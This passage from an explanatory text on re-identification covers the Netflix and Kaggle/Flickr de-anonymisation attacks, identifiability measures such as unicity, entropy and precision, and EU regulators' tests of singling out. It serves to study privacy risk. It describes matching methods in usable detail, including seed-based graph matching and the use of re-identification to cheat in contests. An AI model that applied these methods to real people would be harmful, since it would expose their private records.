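Even after the correction, the example with 26 facts guarantees only a record at least 49% similar to the target's. To conclude that it is the target's own record, one must also assume that the data are sparse by the same measure. Narayanan and Shmatikov's similarity chart uses Sim instead, so it doesn't quite establish that sparsity.

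The theorem also doesn't cover the weighted algorithm they ran on Netflix. Datta and colleagues gave a proof for a close variant, assuming that the target is in the data. Suppose every value the attacker knows is off by at most a fraction γ of its possible range, and let M be the average weight of the known films. The variant's scores are averages over those films, so the target's record scores at least (1 − γ)M and no record can score more than M. If some other record came first, its lead over the second-highest score could be at most γM. So if the top record leads by more than γM, it must be the target's. Datta and colleagues found that the conditions held for 90% of the Netflix records when the errors were below 10%.

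### Simulated attacks on the ratings

In practice an attacker needs far fewer than 26 facts. For the published version of their paper, *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), Narayanan and Shmatikov drew records at random from the Netflix data, took a few films from each, added errors, and ran the weighted algorithm.

| What the attacker knows | Records identified |
|---|---|
| 8 ratings, of which 2 may be wrong, with dates within 14 days | 99% |
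| 2 ratings, with dates within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 ratings of films outside the 500 most rated, of which 2 may be wrong, without dates | 84% |

Two ratings did not identify 32% of the records, but for those the attacker needed only about 3 more bits of information, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely candidates.

The theorem requires more known facts because it has to cover the worst case. With δ at 0.5, it allows a stranger's record to agree with each known fact almost half the time. But few strangers will have given the same film the same rating in the same fortnight. If the chance were one in a thousand for each fact, the same calculation would require three facts instead of 26.

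These were simulations, and the attacker's knowledge came from the records the algorithm was trying to find. A real attacker's knowledge may be flawed in other ways, for example if people mostly talk about films that everyone has seen. The 68% figure also applies only if the attacker knows the target is in the data. Later accounts sometimes missed that the attacker needs knowledge about each person they identify. For example, EPIC's *Netflix Cancels Contest over Privacy Concerns* (2010), from a Washington privacy group, reported that someone who knew how and when one user had rated six movies could identify 99% of the people in the database.

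### The IMDb test

Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the attack with real outside information, using public ratings from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where many people post under their own names. The site's terms restricted automated collection, so they used only a few dozen users (about 50, according to the published version). The algorithm found strong matches for two of them, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15. The first match depended mainly on the ratings and the second mainly on the dates. For nearly all the other users, the eccentricity was no higher than 2.

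Nobody confirmed either match. Narayanan and Shmatikov had no list of which Netflix record belonged to whom, so they relied on the size of the lead to rule out coincidence. A lead of 28 standard deviations is very hard to explain by chance, but it can't be converted into a probability of error because the scores may not follow a bell curve. The two matches are good evidence that public ratings can be enough to find someone's private record. They don't show how many IMDb users an attacker could find, as Narayanan and Shmatikov stressed. Ko and colleagues have since re-run the Netflix attack with language-model agents.

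Narayanan and Shmatikov had firmer evidence from another check, in which they asked some acquaintances for their Netflix rating histories and found two of them in the released data. One record differed from the history in 1 of 306 ratings and the other in 5 of 229. A match across so many ratings is unlikely to be mistaken, though an attacker would rarely have such a long history. Netflix had told contestants that it had perturbed the data, but the comparison also showed that it had changed very little.

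The IMDb matches exposed ratings that the users had not made public. One person's record included films about politics, religion and gay life. In their February 2008 draft, Narayanan and Shmatikov inferred the person's political orientation from it and wondered about his size, because he had disliked a documentary about fast food. In the published version, they dropped the remark about size and warned against drawing conclusions solely from someone's taste in films. The revised argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on guessing what a rating means. Many people would not want their employer to see such a list, and subscribers should decide for themselves whether to share theirs.

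### Why releasing a sample gave little protection

Netflix told contestants that they probably couldn't reliably find even their own ratings, partly because it had released less than a tenth of its data. Sampling protected the subscribers whose records were left out, but it could protect those included only if attackers could not rule out that a matching record belonged to someone similar and that the target's own record was missing.

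Narayanan and Shmatikov tested their algorithm by running it twice on the same target, once with the target's record in the data and once with it deleted. When enough of the target's films were known, the algorithm usually found the record in the first run and reported no match in the second, because no other record stood out.

They also argue that a sparse sample is good evidence of a sparse original. If 20% of all Netflix subscribers had a near-twin in the full database, a random tenth of the database would include about a tenth of those twins, so around 2% of the released records would have a visible twin. A publisher could hide the twins by releasing only one record from each cluster, but this would distort the patterns that contestants needed to predict ratings.

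This is why missing records matter less here than they did for the Cambridge voter list. A man who wasn't registered to vote could easily have shared Governor Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code, but a subscriber whose records weren't released is very unlikely to have given the same ratings to the same six films, three of them obscure, on nearly the same dates as someone whose records were.

### Netflix's second contest

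Narayanan and Shmatikov published the first draft of their paper two weeks after Netflix released its data in October 2006. Netflix called their claims "absolutely without merit", according to *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2010). In August 2009 the company announced a second contest, which would also have supplied data such as gender and ZIP codes, according to *Netflix Cancels Contest On Privacy Concerns* (Lentini, 2010). These fields would have made matching easier for an attacker who knew roughly where a subscriber lived.

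Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, contacted Netflix that October. A group of people also sued Netflix, alleging, according to EPIC, violations of the Video Privacy Protection Act, a 1988 law against disclosing which videos an identifiable person has rented. Netflix cancelled the contest on 12 March 2010, saying that it had settled the lawsuit and reached an understanding with the FTC. KDnuggets' *Next Neflix Prize cancelled due to privacy concerns* (2010) reproduces the announcement.

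The settlement left the legal question open. In a letter closing the FTC's investigation, Mithal (2010), an associate director at the agency, wrote that neither the investigation nor its closure established whether a violation had occurred. Netflix had promised to give any future dataset only to researchers who accepted contractual limits on its use, and to add safeguards against re-identification.

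Narayanan and Shmatikov regretted the cancellation. They had expected Netflix to ask subscribers for permission or to let researchers analyse the data through an online system with differential privacy. In a comment on their letter, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky replied that a company had no reason to take on such a difficult problem when it could keep its data private. He predicted that only small groups of vetted researchers would get access, under contract, an arrangement much like the one Netflix had just promised the FTC.

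### Winning a machine-learning contest by re-identification

An attacker can also use linkage to cheat in a contest. The Netflix Prize judged entries on secret ratings, and a contestant who identified some subscribers might learn their true ratings from elsewhere. Narayanan and Shmatikov estimated that knowing the true ratings of about 1.1% of subscribers would reduce a leading entry's error by 1%, roughly the gap between first and twentieth place in November 2007. They assumed that the error falls in proportion to the number of subscribers identified, but the contest used root mean squared error, which falls about half as fast, so the share needed would be nearer 2%.

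In *Link Prediction by De-anonymization* (2011), Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein describe de-anonymising the data from another contest. The platform Kaggle had published part of a social network, with 1,133,547 numbered accounts and 7,237,983 links between them. Contestants received another 8,960 possible links, half of them real and half fake, and had to estimate how likely each was to be real. During the contest, contestants learned on the forum that the network was the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose links were public. Narayanan's team collected its own copy of part of Flickr, then matched numbered accounts to real ones.

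The team had no ratings or dates to compare, so they used the pattern of links. They started with a few reliable matches, called *seeds*. Accounts that many others link to are likely to appear near the top of both copies, and 27 of the 30 most-linked accounts in the Kaggle data were also among the top 30 in the team's copy. To match them, the team compared how much the followers of each pair of accounts overlapped, because two accounts that share many followers in one copy should also share many in the other. They matched ten accounts this way by eye.

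After the contest, they showed that a computer could do this step with *simulated annealing*. The program starts from a random pairing of the accounts and repeatedly swaps two of them. It keeps swaps that make the overlaps agree better, and early on it sometimes accepts a worse pairing to avoid getting stuck.

From the seeds the matches spread through the network. For each unmatched Kaggle account, the algorithm looked for the Flickr account with the most similar set of already matched neighbours, using

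similarity = shared neighbours / √(neighbours of one × neighbours of the other)

If two accounts have three matched neighbours each and share two of them, their similarity is 2/3. In the first stage, the team accepted a match only if the accounts shared at least four matched neighbours, had a similarity of at least 0.5, and beat the next-best candidate by at least 0.2. The last condition serves the same purpose as the eccentricity test. The team then used each accepted match to find more.

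The first stage matched about 120,000 accounts, and 99.3% of the matches that the team could later check were correct. After a second stage with looser rules, the team had matched 79.7% of the accounts in the test, with 97.8% accuracy. The team could look up a link only if it had matched the accounts at both ends, so these matches covered 64.7% of the test links.

For the final entry, the team kept the more reliable matches and looked up 57.0% of the answers directly. Some accounts had several possible matches. If none of the candidates for one account had a link on Flickr to any of the candidates for the other, the team answered that the link was fake, which settled another 18.7%. For the rest, they trained an ordinary prediction model on the links they had already identified.

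The entry came first among 119 teams with an AUC of 0.981. AUC is the probability that an entry ranks a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen fake one. The runners-up reached 0.969 by prediction alone. Once the team had a clear lead, they told the organisers what they were doing and offered to withdraw, but the organisers allowed the method.

The links were already public, so this attack exposed no private information, but anyone who could match the accounts could easily cheat by looking up the answers. Re-identifying people in a private dataset does them more harm, but it may be less useful for cheating because an imperfectly related public source may not contain the contest's answers.

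Narayanan and colleagues recommend that contests restrict outside data, but doubt that a rule would be enough. The Netflix Prize required potential winners to submit their code, which would expose someone who had just looked up the answers. A contestant could still train a complicated model on answers obtained by re-identification and submit only the model. A small advantage gained this way would be hard to spot, and the Kaggle team won by only 0.012.

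To protect network data, several researchers proposed versions of k-anonymity, but they tested them only on small networks and against attackers who didn't have a second copy of the network. Frank McSherry and Ilya Mironov showed how Netflix could have run its contest with differential privacy, mainly by releasing noisy statistics about how ratings of different films vary together. Contestants would then have worked without individual records, which would have ruled out some of their algorithms.

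## Measuring identifiability: uniqueness, anonymity sets and false matches

The Netflix and Kaggle attacks each had their own test of success. To compare datasets, or to judge whether one is safe to release, researchers use more general measures. These can disagree about who is most exposed, as a small invented example shows. A library releases seven pseudonymised cards:

| Card | Branch | Age | Loans this year |
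|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eastside | 30–39 | 12 |
| 2 | Eastside | 30–39 | 12 |
| 3 | Mill Lane | 60–69 | 47 |
| 4 | Mill Lane | 60–69 | 1 |
| 5 | Mill Lane | 60–69 | 1 |
| 6 | Mill Lane | 60–69 | 1 |
| 7 | Eastside | 60–69 | 5 |

An attacker knows that Priya and Leo both have library cards. Priya is in her thirties and uses the Eastside branch, while Leo is in his sixties and uses Mill Lane. The attacker also saw each of them borrow a book.

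*Unicity* is the share of feature combinations of a given size that fit exactly one record, so it measures how often knowing that many facts leads to a single record. Only card 7 has a unique combination of branch and age group, so neither Priya nor Leo is unique, and the dataset's unicity on those two facts is 1/7, or 14%.

By *anonymity-set size*, Priya looks more exposed, because only two cards fit her description and four fit Leo's.

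*Remaining entropy* measures how uncertain the attacker still is when some candidates are likelier than others. If pᵢ is the probability that record i belongs to the target, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Priya's two cards are equally likely to be hers, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. In Leo's group, card 3 accounts for 47 of the 50 loans. Someone who borrows often is more likely to be seen borrowing, so the probability that card 3 is Leo's is 94%, and only 0.42 bits of uncertainty remain. Leo is now easier to identify than Priya, although twice as many cards fit him.

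An attack's *precision* is the share of the attacker's named matches that are right, and its *recall* is the share of all targets correctly matched. An attacker who names a card only when at least 90% sure will name card 3 for Leo and no card for Priya. The expected precision is 94%, and the expected recall is 47% because Leo is only one of two targets.

Entropy can mislead too, because it is an average. Suppose one candidate has probability 1/2 and 1,024 others share the rest equally. The entropy is 6 bits, the same as for 64 equally likely candidates, but the attacker's best guess is right half the time rather than one time in 64.

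### Unicity of phone and credit-card records

Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues introduced unicity in 2013 with a study of phone-location records from 1.5 million people. Gadotti and colleagues report that four random points from a person's record, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people. The share was lower in phone records from Shenzhen, China, where four points singled out nearly 75% and further points raised this only to about 80%, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*.

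De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, measured unicity in three months of credit-card purchases by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. For each person, they picked a few purchases at random and counted how many records contained all of them. If only one person went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant on 24 September, anyone who knows about those two visits can find the rest of that person's purchases. For 90% of people, four purchases, each given as a shop and a day, matched only one record. Knowing roughly what each purchase cost raised unicity by 22% on average.

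They then made the data coarser by replacing each shop with a group of 350 nearby shops, each day with a 15-day window, and each price with a wide range, such as $5 to $16. Four purchases now singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten singled out more than 80%.

Random purchases tend to come from the times and places where people shop most, so they are less revealing than purchases an attacker might choose. The averages also hide differences between groups. Four purchases singled out 93% of women and 89% of men, and 93% of people with high incomes but 88% of those with low incomes. How people divided their time between shops best distinguished these groups.

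The study counts a person as "reidentified" when only one record fits. Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer object to this on two grounds in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2018), a critique they first published in 2016. The 1.1 million customers were probably a fraction of the country's population, so somebody outside the data could have made the same four purchases. And a unique record doesn't by itself show whose it is, which was also ITIF's objection to counting bits.

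They also argue that de Montjoye and colleagues coarsened the data badly, by using fixed ranges and treating each column separately. A fixed range may contain only one person, and coarsening columns one at a time can leave some combinations of values unique. To show a better method, they used a partly artificial version of records on nearly 4 million patients in Californian hospitals. An attacker who knew all the quasi-identifiers could single out 75% of the patients. They grouped similar patients and coarsened the values in each group only as far as necessary to make them identical. With groups of at least two, nobody was unique, and the data lost less information than under the most protective fixed ranges they tried.

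De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, replied that the hospital data was nothing like modern datasets with very many columns, on which these methods fail. Research reviewed by Gadotti and colleagues supports them, showing that even 2-anonymity severely reduces usefulness on several measures once a table has 10 to 15 quasi-identifiers, far fewer than a shopping history across 10,000 shops has.

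The reply is right about the method of protection, but the two objections to the word "reidentified" are correct. The importance of the first objection depends on how fast unicity falls as a dataset grows. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* used records of 1 million people to model location datasets of up to 60 million, and concluded that unicity is unlikely to be low even at that scale.

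### From unique in the sample to unique in the population

A record is *unique in the sample* if no other released record shares its known values, and *unique in the population* if nobody else in the population shares them. Data publishers often defend a release by arguing that a record unique in the sample may not be unique in the population. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) imagine an insurer that publishes records on 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds one record that matches an employee's birth date, sex, ZIP code and illness. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of its 99,000 other customers.

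Rocher and colleagues estimate how plausible that reply is. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen person has the employee's combination of values, and n the size of the population. The chance that none of the other n − 1 people has it is

ξ = (1 − p)^(n−1)

Golle's birthday formula is a special case in which p is 1/365. If k other people do share the combination, an attacker who picks one of the matching people at random is right with probability 1/(k + 1). Averaging over the possible values of k gives what Rocher and colleagues call *correctness*:

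κ = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np)

The difficulty is finding p. Most combinations never appear in a small sample, and one that appears once could belong to a single person in the population or to a hundred. Rocher and colleagues therefore estimate p from simpler patterns, which a sample does show reliably:

1. They estimate how common each value is in its own column, such as the share of people who are widowed.
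2. For every pair of columns, they measure how strongly the values go together, such as age and widowhood.
3. They build a *Gaussian copula*, a model in which each person has one hidden score per column. The scores follow bell curves and are correlated, with correlations chosen to reproduce the patterns between pairs. The range of each score is cut into intervals, one for each value in the column, sized to match how common the values are.
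4. The probability p is then the chance that all of a person's scores fall into the intervals for the combination in question. They calculate it numerically and put it into the formulas for ξ and κ.

With 15 columns, the model needs 105 correlations instead of a separate count for every possible combination.

To test the method, the researchers took files with up to 9 million records, treated each file as a complete population, and fitted the model to only part of it. They repeated this for 210 selections of columns from five sources, including US census data and a leaked Turkish population register. With a 1% sample, the estimated share of unique people was wrong by 4.1 percentage points on average. For individual records, the model ranked a unique record above a non-unique one about 93% of the time. Of the records it rated more than 95% likely to be unique, 6.7% were not.

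Statisticians had built estimators of population uniqueness before Rocher and colleagues. *Estimating the re-identification risk of clinical data sets* compared four of them on six datasets by simulating an attacker who matches a released subset against the full population. Rocher and colleagues' method estimated population uniqueness significantly better than existing methods in 78 of 80 comparisons. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* uses copulas to estimate the risk from an attacker who starts with a released record and looks for the person it describes. Its method generates an artificial population, draws a sample from it and counts how many matches would be correct.

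Rocher and colleagues' best-known result is that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. In their abstract, they apply the figure to Americans in general, but they calculated it from a 5% census sample of Massachusetts alone.

It also assumes that the attacker has all 15 values and that every one matches the record. *Evaluating Identity Disclosure Risk in Fully Synthetic Health Data* gives an average error rate of 4.26% per field in health data. If errors are independent, 52% of records would have 15 correct fields, so an attacker who required exact matches would miss nearly half the targets. Adding columns makes a correct match more convincing but also makes an exact match more likely to fail.

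Rocher and colleagues also applied their model to Governor Weld. From his birth date, sex and ZIP code, they estimated ξ at 58%, close to the 62% from Golle's method, and κ at 77%. If the attacker had also known that he had five children, and the medical data had recorded this, κ would have been 99.8%.

The 77% is somewhat too high for an attacker who finds one matching record in a small random sample and doesn't know whether the target is in it. A ξ of 58% means that, on average, about 0.54 strangers share the target's details. Each stranger is as likely to be in the sample as the target is, so for every matching record that belongs to a target, about 0.54 belong to strangers, and the match is right about 65% of the time. The correction is small for distinctive people, lowering the chance of a correct match from 97.5% to 95% at a ξ of 95%.

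The insurer's defence therefore fails for detailed records, as Rocher and colleagues argue, but still partly holds when the attacker knows only three fields. Their model also assumes that the released data are a random sample or carry weights that correct any imbalance. One hospital's patients are not a random sample of a state's population, so the publisher would have to estimate the patterns from a census or survey instead.

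### How accuracy falls as the population grows

The 2019 method needs access to some of the records, but researchers often have only a published accuracy figure, such as how often a face-recognition system picked the right person from a thousand photographs. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) use such figures to forecast how accurate the same technique would be among millions.

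Correctness can be averaged over everyone in the pool. If four people share the same details, each has a one-in-four chance of being matched correctly, so together they contribute one expected correct match. An anonymity set of any size also contributes one, so average correctness is the number of anonymity sets divided by the number of people. It falls when newcomers mostly join existing sets instead of starting new ones.

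Rocher and colleagues describe this with a *Pitman–Yor process*, which has two parameters, α and d. One way to picture it is to add people one at a time. When m people already form K sets, the next person starts a new set with probability

(α + dK) / (α + m)

and otherwise joins an existing one, usually a large one. The expected correctness among n people is then

κ(n) = (1/(nd)) × [Γ(1 + α)Γ(n + d + α) / (Γ(d + α)Γ(n + α)) − α]

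where Γ extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. In large populations with d above zero, κ falls roughly in proportion to n^(d−1). If d is 0.9, a tenfold larger population leaves 79% of the previous accuracy. If d is 0.5, it leaves 32%.

The paper restates the two parameters as entropy and *tail complexity*, written γ, which is higher when more of the population has rare combinations. To make a forecast, a researcher fits the two parameters to accuracy figures for at least two pool sizes, then uses them to calculate κ for the larger population.

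In the paper's example, a technique is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000, and the forecast for 10,000 is about 21%. A population with about 2,150 equally common combinations would give almost the same figures. With 10,000 people, nearly every combination already belongs to someone, so adding more people cannot raise the number of correct matches above about 2,150.

They tested the forecasts on 476 accuracy curves. Exact matching used demographic data, browser settings and artificial data. Sparse matching used a few items from long lists, such as shopping baskets. Robust matching used machine learning on faces, movements, contacts or writing. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error in percentage points:

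| Population compared with the largest pool measured | Exact | Sparse | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 5.1 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| 100 times larger | 12.2 | 10.4 | 18.3 |
| 1,000 times larger | 29.0 | 32.6 | 23.4 |

These errors are a reason to treat forecasts for the whole world with caution. From tests on a million faces, the model predicts that Google's FaceNet, given one photograph, would pick the right person 62% of the time from a population of 7.53 billion, about 7,500 times larger than the one tested. Many of the thousandfold tests started from far fewer people, so the face forecast may be more accurate than the last row suggests, but nobody has checked it.

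The predicted differences between techniques are more reliable. Identifying authors by their writing style, or phone users by whom they contact, works well in small groups, but accuracy drops quickly above 100 to 1,000 people. Face recognition and browser fingerprinting lose accuracy much more slowly. Some techniques also have too little information to be more accurate. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* reports a low success rate for picking the one genome that matched a photograph, even when researchers used the person's actual traits instead of guessing them from the photograph.

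Tail complexity also explains why the popular rule that 33 bits identify anyone on Earth, which treats all combinations as equally common, is unreliable. With an average of 40 bits, correctness among the world's population could be 99% if few people have rare combinations, or 45% if the tail is heavy, because some people then have far more bits than needed and others far too few.

Treating all combinations as equally common can also make uniqueness seem to fall too steeply as the population grows. *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (2018) found that five random apps singled out 46% of a million phone users and 32% of 3.5 million. If all combinations had been equally common, the second figure would have been about 7%.

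### False matches when the target may be missing

All these accuracy figures assume that the target is in the pool, which researchers call *closed-set* identification. A real attacker often doesn't know this. Suppose an attack correctly names 60% of the targets who are in the pool and wrongly names 2% of those who are not. Its precision then depends heavily on how many targets are in the pool to begin with. For 10,000 targets:

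| Targets in the pool | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 100 | 97% |
| 5% | 300 | 190 | 61% |
| 1% | 60 | 198 | 23% |

The attack is equally good in every row. In the last row, wrong matches outnumber correct ones because almost everyone the attacker looks for is missing from the data. The 60% figure measures how the attack performs on people known to be in the data, such as an employer's own staff, so reporting it alone gives little information about how the attack would perform on names from a phone book.

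Unicity can't show how many of an attacker's matches are wrong, because it compares released records only with one another. Most of those matches could be wrong even if every record in the dataset is unique.

An attacker can improve precision by abstaining from doubtful matches, as in the eccentricity test. Suppose a stricter threshold halves the share of targets in the pool who are named correctly, to 30%, but reduces the share of targets outside it who are wrongly given a name to 0.1%. If 1% of 10,000 targets are in the pool, the attacker gets 30 right names and about 10 wrong ones, which raises precision from 23% to 75%. A blackmailer looking for any victim may accept the lower recall, but someone looking for one particular person can't, because abstaining on that person means failure.

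A study that forces the attacker to name someone for every target misses part of the threat. A study is more informative if it reports precision and recall at several thresholds and states what share of targets are in the pool.

The organisers of the Heritage Health Prize, a contest based on insurance claims, allowed for the possibility that an attacker's target was not in the released data. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes a simulated attacker who picks a patient from the wider insured population without knowing whether that patient is in the data, then searches for a match. The researchers ran the simulation 10,000 times and averaged the success rate. This average measures the risk across the whole insured population, but it understates the risk to patients in the released data because it includes people whom the attacker could not have found there.

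False matches can hurt people too. An employer who wrongly links a worker to a record of addiction treatment may deny the worker a promotion, and the worker may never learn why.

### Average and worst-case risk

Two datasets can have the same average correctness even though the risk to individuals is very different. If everyone in a dataset shares their details with 19 others, each person has a 5% chance of being matched correctly. If instead slightly under 5% of people are unique and the rest are in very large anonymity sets, the average is still about 5%, but an attacker can match the unique people every time.

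Rocher and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that a low average doesn't make a release safe. Their model predicts that when the tail is heavy, the number of unique people keeps growing with the population, even though their share falls. A larger dataset can therefore expose more people while its published risk rate falls. Their method can estimate how many people are unique, but success rates alone aren't enough to identify them.

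k-anonymity limits the worst case directly, but only if the publisher has chosen the right quasi-identifiers. An average is more useful for judging whether a mass attack would be worthwhile. A publisher who reports both, along with the assumptions about what the attacker knows, gives people a better idea of their own risk.

Some publishers check their data's protection with a *motivated intruder test* rather than a formula. Teams attack the data using resources that a determined outsider might have. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) applied this test to search data prepared for sharing under the EU's Digital Markets Act. When the researchers simulated larger and smaller populations, the expected share of people identified hardly changed.

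That finding follows largely from how they built the simulation, which draws each person's vulnerability from a fixed distribution and holds the teams' capacity constant. Adding people therefore can't make anyone harder to distinguish, although the 2025 scaling law describes that effect. A test by real teams still shows what those teams could do, including attacks that no formula covered, but it can't rule out that a different team would do better.

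### What a review of real attacks counted

The best-known attempt to measure how often re-identification succeeds in practice is *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (2011). El Emam, Jonker and colleagues screened more than 1,500 articles that had appeared by October 2010. They counted only attacks that identified people in real datasets, which excluded estimates of uniqueness and simulations that identified nobody, and they also left out attacks on genomic data. Fourteen attacks remained, six of them on health data. The fourteen included the Weld, AOL and Netflix cases.

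Eleven of the attacks had a clear success rate. The average was 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 48%. For health data alone, the average was 34%, with an interval from 0% to 74%.

These averages don't estimate anyone's chance of being identified. The 26% is almost exactly the plain mean of the eleven percentages, so an expert witness who identified 18 of 20 cancer patients counts as much as an attack on 4.4 million records. Pooling the records instead gives a success rate of about 0.2%, but that doesn't estimate the chance either, because some attackers stopped after one person. Sweeney's attack counts as 1 of 135,000, although she was looking only for Weld. Both figures mix the difficulty of the attack with the number of people the attacker tried to find.

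El Emam and colleagues put more weight on how well the data had been protected. Only two of the fourteen attacks were on data that met an existing standard. One matched UK census records against a household survey and produced few confirmed matches. The other, the government-commissioned test of HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule, produced only two correct matches. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to decide whether de-identification works.

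That conclusion is fair, but their standard suits some data better than others. They note that the Netflix data would have failed Safe Harbor because it contained dates. But Narayanan and Shmatikov's simulations showed that removing the dates would still have left most subscribers exposed to an attacker who knew several of the less popular films they had rated.

The averages may also be too high, because researchers have little reason to publish failed attacks, or too low, because criminals have reason to hide successful ones. El Emam and colleagues calculated that a plausible number of unpublished studies could change the average substantially. They also found that the attackers had checked their matches in 11 of the 14 cases, which may not be typical. *Evaluating Identity Disclosure Risk in Fully Synthetic Health Data* cites another review, in which researchers could verify a suspected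 match only 23% of the time.

The review left out El Emam's role in the company Privacy Analytics. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) disclosed in *Correction* that he had founded it, and that all four authors did consulting work on de-identification. This doesn't invalidate the review's counts, which others can check.

More attacks have been reported since. Researchers re-identified patients in medical records that Australia's health department had released for 10% of the population. Journalists found German politicians in the supposedly anonymous browsing histories of 3 million people. In 2019 the *New York Times* identified Donald Trump's tax records in a public sample of data on top earners. Gadotti and colleagues also cite a member of the clergy who reportedly resigned after someone identified him in location data from the dating app Grindr. These cases show that attacks continue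 outside the laboratory, but as with the original fourteen, nobody knows how many attempts failed.

*Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* extended the search for known attacks to November 2024, looking for the circumstances that made them possible and favouring cases with verified matches. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* still relies on the 2011 review for its count of attacks on health data, and notes that none of them involved clinical text. It recommends keeping records in a secure environment where approved researchers can't bring in another dataset to match against. This blocks the kind of join Sweeney used, though an analyst may still recognise a neighbour from memory.

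## Singling a person out without knowing the name

A unique record doesn't by itself show whose it is, as ITIF and Sánchez and colleagues both objected. That protects people from an attacker who wants a name, but an online advertiser may only want to recognise a returning visitor.

The EDPB describes such a case in its draft guidelines of July 2026. Several websites use the same advertising company. They send it the pages each visitor opened and a code computed from the visitor's device *fingerprint*, but no names, email addresses or IP addresses. A fingerprint is a combination of settings such as browser, operating system, screen resolution and time zone. The same device produces the same code on every site, so the company can combine the pages a visitor opened on different sites into a profile and use it to choose which adverts to show.

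The EDPB counts these visitors as identified. It defines identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. A name is only one way to distinguish someone. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, "the person in a black suit who is walking a dog" may describe only one person.

The case is hard because the company recognises a device without identifying its owner. At an EDPB event in December 2025, some participants asked the board to reconsider using singling out as a criterion. Others insisted that an identifier is personal data if a company can use it to target individuals, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*.

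The sceptics are right that a device's code or fingerprint does not always single out one person. A family may share a tablet, and two people who bought the same phone and never changed its settings may have the same fingerprint. But a phone usually has one user, and a company can harm that user without knowing their name. For example, it can show adverts for expensive loans to someone who has read about gambling debts on another site. A name matters more for other harms. An employer who wants to know which worker has debts can't find out from a code alone.

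Isolating a record doesn't always give anyone this power. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes another example from the EDPB's guidelines, a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but nothing connects the answers to a person, so the data can still be anonymous. Unlike the advertising company, which recognises the same device on every visit, the cinema can't recognise a respondent who returns to buy a ticket.

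### The three tests of 2014

EU regulators made singling out a test of anonymity long before these guidelines. In *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014), the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, asked whether someone could use a supposedly anonymous dataset to single out an individual, link records about them, or infer information about them. A dataset can fail any one of these three tests and pass the other two.

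*Singling out* means isolating records that identify an individual in the dataset. Suppose a laboratory measures the reaction times of fifty volunteers once each, to the millisecond, and publishes the list. If all fifty times differ, "the person who took 231 milliseconds" isolates one record. But reaction times vary between attempts, so nobody can match that record to another one, and the list has no other column from which to infer anything.

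*Linkability* is the ability to link at least two records about the same person or group of people, within one database or across two. Suppose a swimming pool and a library have the same members. Both publish each member's usual day of visit and replace the member's street with a code, which is the same in both files. Each code covers 70 people, with ten visiting on each day of the week in both files. A pool record and a library record with the same code must come from the same group of 70 people, but nobody can isolate one of them or use the code to guess a member's day better than by chance.

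*Inference* means deducing, with significant probability, the value of one attribute from the values of others. In an example from the EDPB, a manager sees only the totals from a staff survey. The whole team took part, and nobody rated the company culture above 3 out of 5. If four people answered 2 and four answered 3, the manager has no individual record to isolate or link, but still learns that all eight are critical of the culture.

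The Working Party then judged common techniques by whether each risk remained. (Anonymeter, a later software tool, turns the three tests into scores.) These are four of its verdicts:

| Technique | Singling out still a risk? | Linkability still a risk? | Inference still a risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| k-anonymity | No | Yes | Yes |
| ℓ-diversity | No | Yes | May not |
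| Differential privacy | May not | May not | May not |

The Working Party reasoned that k-anonymity prevents singling out because at least k people share the same values. It gave no mathematical definition of singling out, so nobody could prove or disprove this claim.

### Predicate singling out

Cohen and Nissim (2019) gave a definition in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*. A publisher holds a dataset of n rows, one per person, drawn at random from some population. The publisher releases something computed from it, such as a coarsened table, a set of statistics or synthetic data. The attacker sees the release and responds with a *predicate*, a condition that is true or false of any person. The attacker *isolates* a row if exactly one row in the original dataset meets the condition. Testing the condition on the original rows lets the definition apply to every kind of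 release, including those that contain no rows.

A publisher can't be expected to prevent all isolation, because an attacker can isolate a row by luck. Suppose the dataset contains 365 random Americans. An attacker who has seen nothing at all can answer "born on 15 March". Any given person fits with probability 1/365, and the chance that exactly one of them does is

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%

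In general, a condition that is true of a share w of the population isolates a row with probability

n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1)

Cohen and Nissim call w the condition's *weight*. The formula peaks when w is 1/n, at about 37% for any dataset of reasonable size (the limit is 1/e).

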